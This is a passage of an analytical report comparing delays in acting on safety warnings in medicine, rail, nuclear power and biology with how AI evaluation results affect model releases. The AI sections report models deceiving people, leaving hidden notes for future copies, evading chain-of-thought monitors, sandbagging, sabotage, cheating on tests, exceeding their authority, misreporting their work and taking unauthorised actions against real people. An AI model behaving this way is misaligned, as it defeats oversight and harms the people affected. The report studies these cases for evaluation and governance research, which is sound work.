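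Evidence of harm from uneven adoption would be that developers who adopted a safeguard fell behind because of its cost, and that the developers who overtook them had more incidents. Catastrophes are too rare to use in any of these comparisons, so researchers would have to count near misses, such as agents that get out of a test environment. Companies would have to report near misses whether or not they had adopted the safeguard.

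## How long other safety fields took to act on what they knew

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process nearly three years after the first measurements of sycophancy were published. We can't tell from one young industry whether that is slow, but medicine, railways, nuclear power and genetic engineering have much longer records. We can also use those records to check whether people act on a danger once they know enough about it. If they did, the delay would depend mostly on the quality of the evidence.

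### Where the 17-year figure comes from

Medical research supposedly takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure goes back to Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). They chose nine procedures that a landmark trial had supported, such as flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack, and looked up how widely doctors were using each one. The calculation has four steps:

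1. They divided each procedure's current rate of use by the years since its trial. Flu vaccination had reached 55% in about 29 years, or 1.9 percentage points a year.
2. They averaged the nine results and got 3.2 points a year.
3. They assumed that use started at zero and rose in a straight line, so that it would take 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years to reach 50%.
4. They added roughly a year for journals to accept and print the original study, for a total of about 17.

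The 17-year figure is therefore the time until half of patients get a treatment, which is much later than its first use. The nine rates behind this average also vary widely. Going by the dates of the cited sources, cholesterol screening gained about 6 percentage points a year and would have reached half of patients in under 9 years. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks gained about 1 point a year and would have needed 45 years. Averaging the nine waiting times instead of the rates gives about 20 years.

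Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that quantified delays in health research and found that few of them measured the same thing. Three separate studies arrived at 17 years, but their agreement doesn't confirm the figure because they measured different delays. One traced chains of citations in the care of newborn babies, another ran from the discovery of a drug to its sale, and only the third, by Balas and Boren, ended with use in practice.

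Morris and colleagues also criticised Balas and Boren for adding up stages from unrelated studies. One of those studies found that evidence took 6 to 13 years to reach expert recommendations, and Balas and Boren used the low end. Morris and colleagues said the full range would make the total 17 to 23 years. This correction is doubtful, because Balas and Boren allowed 6.3 years for evidence to reach reviews and textbooks, then subtracted that from 15.6 years to get the remaining 9.3. A longer wait for reviews and textbooks would shorten the wait afterwards and leave the total near 17 years. The stronger objection is that an estimate from nine procedures, which assumes use grows at a constant rate up to an arbitrary 50%, can't establish a typical delay for medicine, let alone for AI.

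Balas and Boren's explanation for the delay holds up better than their estimate of its length. A general physician who wanted to keep up would have had to read 19 articles a day, every day of the year, so researchers could not count on doctors noticing a published result. Simple reminders at the time of a decision worked better, raising doctors' use of preventive care by about 13% across 33 studies with 1,547 clinicians.

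### Catheter infections in Michigan

Intensive-care doctors often run a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can get into the blood along it. When Michigan's hospitals started a joint safety project in 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended five cheap precautions: washing hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing unneeded catheters. Hospitals could already have taken all five, but only 19% of those that joined the project included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits.

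*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a program in which each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead efforts to reduce infections. Staff put the catheter supplies on one cart, followed a checklist, and stopped any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, and six weeks later 64% of hospitals had it on the carts. Infection-control specialists in each hospital counted infections using a common definition, and the units saw their own numbers every month.

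The study covered 103 units and 375,757 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% reduction after adjusting for differences between hospitals. The lower rates lasted at least another 18 months, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

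The researchers could not assign units at random because every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. In addition, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the project. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that the extra attention to infections, rather than the five precautions, might have caused the improvement. Either way, hospitals improved without any new discovery about infection.

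This case supports the organisational explanation. A skipped step was an indisputable threshold for stopping the procedure, and whoever noticed one had the authority to stop it. The incentive explanation is weaker here, since the precautions cost little and an infection cost about 45,000 dollars to treat. It may still explain some of the earlier neglect, because hospitals could often pass that cost on to insurers. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped paying extra for these infections only in October 2008.

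### Surgical checklists in Ontario

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams stopped three times during an operation to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, allergies and the sponge count. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

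Governments took less than 17 years to act on surgical safety checklists. Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national checklist programmes when the study came out in January 2009, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist from July 2010, 18 months after the study.

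To see whether patients benefited, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 procedures before the checklists with a similar number afterwards. The three studies differed in what people measured as well as in what they found:

| | Michigan | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 103 intensive-care units | 8 hospitals | 101 hospitals |
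| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory reporting |
| What hospitals tracked | Infections | Complications and deaths | Use of the checklist |
| Main result | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days fell from 7.7 to 1.4 | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance |

Checklists could still be useful despite the Ontario result. The odds of death fell by 9%. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, but not with the fall of nearly half seen in the eight hospitals. Complications hardly changed, at 3.86% before and 3.82% after.

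One reason may be that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on medical error, doubted such numbers in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. After one Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for the patients in those operations. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams have less time to complete it when a patient is in serious trouble. A lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because although Ontario didn't require formal team training, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

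The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were watching the results. In its four hospitals in rich countries, which were the most like Ontario's, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both reasons are probably part of the answer. A Michigan unit that filled in its forms but kept infecting patients would have seen the infections in its monthly figures, whereas an Ontario hospital could report perfect compliance without knowing whether its patients were any safer. A rule that only required AI developers to report that they had run a safety test would have the same weakness. Ontario gives some support to the objection to premature rules, since governments spread the checklist before anyone had tested it in a randomised trial. The checklist mostly produced false assurance,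 though, and Urbach and colleagues found little sign that it did harm.

### Fifty years to stop a train automatically

On 20 August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on on a single-track line near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. One train had a written order to wait in a siding until the other had passed, but it ran past the siding at nearly 30 miles an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the engineer had probably misread a hand signal and never read the order. The line had no automatic signals, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970), so a single misunderstanding was enough to cause the crash.

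In 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" where passenger trains have to meet other trains. This recommendation, quoted in a column in the trade magazine Railway Age, was much weaker than the call for *positive train control* that later accounts, such as DeSmog's *How This U.S. Rail Safety Measure Has Been Delayed for 44 Years* (2014), date to that year. Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the crew fails to. The satellite positioning that many modern systems use did not exist yet, but cruder devices did, and federal regulators had ordered 49 railroads to install some of them as early as 1922.

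The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that positive train control would have prevented. Eleven people died in one near Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996, and four crew members died in another in Anding, Mississippi, in 2005. After both crashes, the NTSB recommended the technology to the railroad involved, but it could not require anyone to install it.

On 12 September 2008, a commuter-train engineer who had been texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train. Twenty-five people died. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, and President Bush signed it 34 days after the crash. The Rail Safety Improvement Act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains and on the largest railroads' busy freight lines carrying certain hazardous materials.

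The railroads missed that deadline. In 2015 Congress gave them three more years, and up to two years beyond that if they had made enough progress. To qualify for the second extension, the largest railroads had to be running or formally demonstrating the system on most of the track that needed it, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Most of the others only had to have started a demonstration on one stretch. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of required track. Some of the delay came from the engineering, because nearly 100 railroads use each other's track and every locomotive has to communicate with every system it meets.

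Paraventi (2019), in *50th anniversary of fatal train crash*, puts most of the blame on Congress, which fits the extensions after 2008 better than the 38 years before. Incentives may also explain part of the delay, since railroads would pay for the equipment and passengers would benefit, but the equipment was very expensive even relative to its benefits to everybody. An NTSB board member quoted in Metro Magazine said that the preventable accidents had killed nearly 300 people and injured about 6,700 in half a century, which is about six deaths a year. American officials valued preventing one death at roughly 10 million dollars, so preventing these deaths would be worth about 60 million dollars a year, before counting injuries and damage. Federal grants and loans for the system came to 3.4 billion dollars, only part of the total cost. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote its detailed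 rules in 2010, it estimated that the costs would be about 20 times the safety benefits.

According to the incentive explanation, companies reject safeguards that are worth their cost to society. But the regulator's own estimate did not clearly show that this one was. One can reasonably object that such estimates undervalue lives, or that the public is right to care more about 25 deaths at once than about 25 separate ones. Still, the long delay was partly due to real disagreement about whether the technology was worth the money, and it took a terrible crash to settle that disagreement.

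### The warning before Three Mile Island

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants. American nuclear operators learned much of their safety discipline only after an accident that one of their suppliers had foreseen.

Many reactors keep their cooling water under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. A tank called the pressurizer, with a cushion of steam at the top, holds the pressure steady, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high. In the 1970s, operators judged how much water the reactor had from the water level in this tank. That works in normal conditions but fails badly when the relief valve sticks open:

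1. Steam escapes through the valve and the pressure falls.
2. Water around the hot fuel starts to boil, and the bubbles push water up into the pressurizer.
3. The level in the pressurizer rises although the reactor is losing water.
4. Operators, whose training has taught them never to let the tank fill up, turn down the emergency pumps that are replacing the lost water.

This happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and blocked the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so the fuel stayed cool enough and nothing serious happened.

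Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the plant had been lucky. In February 1978 he wrote a memo warning that the same mistake at full power could uncover and damage the fuel, and urged the company to send operators new instructions. Staff who dealt with customers worried that following the instructions might cause a different problem by filling the whole system with water. That August they passed the question to another department, which never gave them a proper answer, and the instructions never went out.

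The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had investigated Davis-Besse too, but did not warn other plants about the operators' mistake. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, kept raising his concerns about the plant and finally met with two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

Six days later the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running at 97% power. The operators saw the pressurizer level rise and turned down the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half of the core melted, although the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. Within days the NRC told plants with similar reactors that operators must not rely on the pressurizer level alone, which was essentially the instruction Dunn had wanted 13 months before the accident.

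The organisational explanation fits this case best. Dunn understood the danger and could describe it precisely, so the finding wasn't immature. Writing to a handful of customers would have cost the company almost nothing, so incentives explain little. The question went unanswered because no department was responsible for getting it answered, and, as with Challenger, the people who needed the warning never heard it.

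A presidential commission led by John Kemeny reported in October 1979 and told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every American nuclear plant and circulates reports of mishaps, so that operators in Pennsylvania learn about a valve failure in Ohio.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power, and its early members could have ignored it. The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why they mostly didn't. Every utility believed that one more serious accident, at anybody's plant, could end the whole industry. INPO therefore presented its grades to the chief executives as a group, and they had good reason to pressure the worst performer. The industry's own insurance company also required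 INPO membership for coverage.

INPO's peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect, until the NRC shut it down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the plant's owner a letter condemning its management, and the company's chairman and president both soon left. Rees concludes that peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant, by then an INPO member for more than 20 years, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor.

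A disaster at one AI company could bring harsh rules for all of them, much as it could for nuclear utilities. But the utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost nothing when a neighbour ran its plant well. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, which makes it harder for them to disclose their mishaps or help a rival improve.

### From a letter to laboratory rules in two years

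In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some of them worried that they might make a common gut bacterium resistant to antibiotics, or give it genes from a virus that causes cancer. Nobody had evidence that such bacteria would hurt anyone. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* that asked scientists everywhere to put off the two riskiest types of experiment. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to draw up rules.

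As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to how dangerous they guessed each experiment to be. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

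The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airtight rooms, and banned some experiments altogether. Universities had to set up committees to check the work, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several federal grants after he put spliced genes into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

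The immaturity explanation does not fit this case well. The scientists could not measure the risk at all, yet they wrote workable rules by limiting what could escape rather than predicting the effects of an escape. Training AI agents without access to the live internet follows the same approach.

The incentive explanation fits this case much better. Nearly everyone who could do the experiments worked at a university and depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its rules without a new law. During a pause, these scientists lost some months of publications but no sales. The guidelines were voluntary for private companies, but hardly any companies were doing this work in 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, and that this was no longer true. Frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers,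 and no single funder could halt their work by withdrawing a grant.

### How the cases compare

| Finding | Binding rule | Years between | What closed the gap | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five precautions prevent catheter infections (before 2003) | None at first; hospitals volunteered | – | Local leaders, monthly figures and authority to stop a colleague | Organisational |
| A checklist may halve surgical deaths (2009) | Ontario's reporting duty (2010) | 1.5 | A striking study and a cheap remedy | Premature-rule objection, in part |
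| Automatic control could prevent train collisions (1970) | Rail Safety Improvement Act (2008) | 38, and 50 to completion | 25 deaths at Chatsworth | Incentive, with some immaturity |
| Operators may cut off cooling water by mistake (1977) | NRC instructions (1979) | 1.5 | The accident at Three Mile Island | Organisational |
| Spliced genes might create dangerous microbes (1974) | NIH guidelines (1976) | 2 | A voluntary pause and conditions on grants | Incentive |

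How quickly a field acted is a poor measure of success. Ontario and the nuclear industry both took about 18 months, but Ontario's rule brought no clear benefit and the nuclear instructions came too late to prevent the accident. The starting dates are also debatable. Automatic train control took almost a century if counted from the federal order of 1922, but much less than 50 years if counted from the first recommendation to name the modern system.

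Knowledge alone did not change practice in any of these cases. Better evidence doesn't reliably come with shorter delays either. Biologists had binding rules within two years for a danger they had only imagined, while Congress took 38 years to require a remedy for train collisions that kept killing people.

### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

The rail and nuclear cases are famous because a warning came true. Historians who work backwards from an accident usually find someone who predicted it, but they rarely look for people who predicted accidents that never happened.

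Suppose engineers in an industry issue 200 warnings, 10 of them correct, and managers act on a random half of the 200. They miss five correct warnings, and five accidents follow. A historian who studies those accidents will find that managers ignored a warning before each one, even though they acted on half of all warnings. To prevent all five accidents, the managers would have had to act on all 200 warnings, including the 190 that were wrong. In 1978, Dunn's colleagues had a plausible worry that following his memo would cause damage, even though the memo looks unmistakable now.

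Genetic engineering is a partial exception to this bias. The feared microbes never appeared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. One can see this as a false alarm or as a sensible precaution that people dropped once they knew more. The precaution at least imposed little burden and was easy to reverse.

Other quick responses went worse. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people got the injection that autumn. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Medicine has also adopted treatments without evidence. Morris and colleagues note that doctors gave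 heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive measure for 25 years without any proof that it worked.

Because of this bias, these five cases can't show how often organisations ignore good warnings or how long the average delay is. They are better evidence of where warnings stop being passed on. Investigators could trace Dunn's memo to the point where it stopped, and they would have found the same point if his warning had been wrong.

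## Do evaluations change release decisions?

AI safety research has produced evaluations more readily than anything else, and the leading companies publish the results in long reports, called system cards, with each major model. But an evaluation, like a surgical checklist, protects people only if it leads someone to act differently.

To know whether an evaluation result changed a release, we would need to know what the company would have done without it. Outsiders almost never know that, so they must rely on a few documented cases.

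### From outside tests to a decision procedure

In early 2023 ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. It wanted to know whether a model could get money, copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. In one exercise GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, that it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. ARC found that GPT-4 was bad at the overall task. But ARC had tested early versions, and OpenAI had not yet published any rule about what it would do if such a test showed that a model was dangerous.

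Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed a procedure for using such tests. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and for alignment, meaning whether a model would use those capabilities to do harm. The procedure covers a model's whole life:

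1. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models and tries to predict what the new one will be able to do.
2. During the run, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, the developer pauses, looks for the cause, and changes the training or settles for a weaker model.
3. Before release, the developer's staff, outside researchers and independent auditors test the model. Their results go into a risk assessment, which can recommend restrictions or advise against release.
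4. After release, the developer watches for surprises, writes new tests for them, and can restrict or withdraw the model.

Shevlane and colleagues also suggested, as a cautious rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned.

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that results should "inform (or bind)" decisions, but a company can overrule a result that only informs its decision. Their procedure gave no thresholds, and it left approval by an outside auditor or regulator to a more mature system of governance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from the decision that the evaluation is meant to support. In its example, someone has to decide whether to release a model that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The tester works out which abilities such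 an attack would require, then sets the level at which they become dangerous, so it is clear how the result will be used before anyone runs the test.

### Two tests of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company. In Apollo's simulated tasks, the model deceived people more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It sometimes tried to write self-spreading code or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic released a later version and published Apollo's advice in its system card that May, explaining that the early version had a fault the company had since largely fixed.

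This is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers produce many versions of a model during training and never release most of them, so Anthropic might have replaced the early version anyway. Apollo's advice also applied only to that version, so we can't infer from it what Apollo would have thought of the model Anthropic released.

A different set of tests had a clearer effect. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", and the company released the model with stricter filters and security than it had used before. On the same day it released Claude Sonnet 4 without those measures, and gave the two models' test results as the reason for the difference. Sonnet 4 had done less well on the dangerous tasks, but it was also the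 less capable model overall, so Anthropic may have expected this outcome before it ran the tests.

### The release OpenAI dropped

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan on 28 September. In internal tests, the model followed instructions poorly and was not always honest about what it had done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

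Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult (News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns*). Neither article identifies who made the decision or gives a score that would have been good enough.

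OpenAI's delay of a new model over security concerns is good evidence that a bad result can stop a launch. The model was finished and was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks alone, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that researchers inside the company had raised the concerns, so this time OpenAI acted on the kind of warning that had failed to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

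The timing makes it harder to say how much the tests alone influenced the decision. OpenAI had spent weeks disclosing break-ins by its agents, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump in Washington, so releasing a model that tended to exceed its authority would have been unusually embarrassing that week. The same scores might have had less influence at another time.

OpenAI also gave up less than the word "scrapped" suggests. It kept the base model, and Jain said the company would look for the cause of the problems and train later versions to behave correctly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If Astra replaced the October model, customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned.

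That delay was worthwhile if OpenAI fixed the behaviour, but better scores on the same tests would not be enough to show that it had. Shevlane and colleagues warned that training a model to pass particular tests may improve its conduct only superficially. OpenAI would need tests it had kept out of training.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability in OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

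OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on known flaws. The answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer itself. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

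On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September and started releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions.

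The Critical rating therefore determined which safeguards OpenAI needed but did not stop the release. The company judged that the safeguards it had added "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". They included training to refuse harmful requests and monitors that can halt an agent in the middle of a task. OpenAI warned that these might also interrupt customers' legitimate work.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay was due to the tests and how much to the break-in. The limits on who could use the cyber functions are easier to attribute to the tests,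 because they restrict the ability the tests measured.

OpenAI made a similar decision in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI released the model with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

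### Bad results that changed little

OpenAI published several of the bad results from the Astra tests. Models like Astra write out a *chain of thought*, a record of their reasoning, before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of misconduct. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this record and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

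OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing Astra. The worst results came from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company also put monitors on all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers. Those monitors check both reasoning and actions, so they partly depend on the reasoning record, which had become less reliable. Forkast reports that monitors reading only Astra's actions worked better than they had for Sol, which makes this less of a problem. But OpenAI's published explanation sets no minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model. Two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly expressed concern about the decline in monitorability.

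Outside testers also got worrying results. In simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install). It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and put malware into software repositories, according to Forkast.

One of OpenAI's own tests was more reassuring. Its researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI had designed the test around the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct more than misconduct in general.

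OpenAI kept Astra on sale. A simulated attack harms nobody, and it may not show how often the model would attempt one in real use. But OpenAI didn't say, in either statement it published that week, what result from an outside tester would have led it to withhold the model.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber capability. The company released the model, promised more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. This was roughly what its framework called for, since the company had deliberately set the alert below the dangerous level. The result changed the company's later work, but as far as outsiders can tell, it did not affect the release.

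None of these cases involves a model that failed a test its developer had promised to act on and then went on sale unchanged, which would be a clearer example. One reason is that developers have made few promises specific enough to be broken. Some developers have avoided bad results by doing little testing. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm.

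### What government testers can see and stop

Government testers don't profit from a launch, so they are useful judges of it. But in the United States and Britain, they need the company's consent to test.

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute test their models before release. In August 2026 the White House agreed on a wider voluntary framework with leading AI companies and chose not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of the terms from people familiar with the discussions. A developer can give the government a model, as close to its final form as possible, for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies examine it in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's staff may have only limited use of it in the meantime. The director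 of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that the government may keep secret.

The framework is voluntary, so it gives officials no legal power to block a release. They may still have considerable influence, since few companies would want to launch a model against the advice of the security services. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Unlike with most licences, the public could not see the conditions and a company could not easily appeal.

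The timing also limits what officials can do. Shevlane and colleagues wanted testing to begin before training, when a developer can still choose to build something else. Officials who first see a model when it is nearly finished can suggest a filter or a delay, but they can hardly ask the developer to build a different one.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Testing before release matters most for these models. When Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025 to allow more safety tests, he explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model that August after further testing.

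In Britain, AISI's access to models also depends on agreements with developers. It is a research body inside a government department, not a regulator, and it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a launch. Its access can still be deep, since developers have let it test models with important cyber safeguards turned off.

Such access also carries risks. In July 2026, AISI connected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to the internet for a hacking test. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails to software maintainers. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Shevlane and colleagues had listed harm during testing as a hazard in 2023. AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

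### Whether the results support the conclusions

A system card can list dozens of scores without explaining why they show that a model is safe enough to release. An expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index wrote that the reasoning connecting a test to a risk "is usually absent". Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, made a similar criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often reported that a model did well on dangerous tasks, then called it safe without saying what result would have worried them.

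OpenAI's account of Astra is better on this point, but only in showing why the model qualifies as Critical. An expert can check that by comparing the browser attack with the definition. It is much harder to see why the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once ($1 - 0.915^{10}$).

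That doesn't mean most determined attackers succeed, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and has filters and account checks behind the model's refusals. But much of the argument then depends on those filters and checks, so readers need to know how often an attack gets past all the safeguards together.

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI also told readers to consider Astra's awareness of being tested when interpreting the results. Apollo had found this awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. These corrections were useful, but people who decided on the first day whether to use Astra didn't have them.

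### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders learn about a withheld model only if the company announces it or somebody talks to a reporter. Suppose ten of a company's models fail a safety test, and it acts on half of those results by withholding five models and releasing the rest. If it keeps quiet about the withheld models but publishes full results for the released ones, the public will see five failures and no consequences. If it announces the withheld models but leaves out the other failures, it will appear to withhold every model that fails.

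The most common effect of testing may never become public. When a researcher finds a fault during training and a colleague fixes it, the model can still launch on time, and a count of cancelled launches would miss the change.

Better records would largely settle whether evaluations change release decisions. Before anyone saw the test results, a company would write down its planned release date and restrictions, and the scores that would change either. Afterwards it would add the results, the final decision and the name of the person who made it. An outside auditor could keep the records confidential and publish only the totals.

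Researchers could compare models that narrowly failed an evaluation with models that narrowly passed. These models should be similar in most other ways, so if delays and restrictions were much more common among the models that failed, the evaluation probably caused them. The comparison would need records of every failed attempt, because otherwise a company could retrain a model until it barely passed and report only the last score.

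If half of the narrow failures led to a delay, compared with a tenth of the narrow passes, researchers would need about 20 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One company may take many years to produce that many cases, so competitors would have to give their records to the same auditor.

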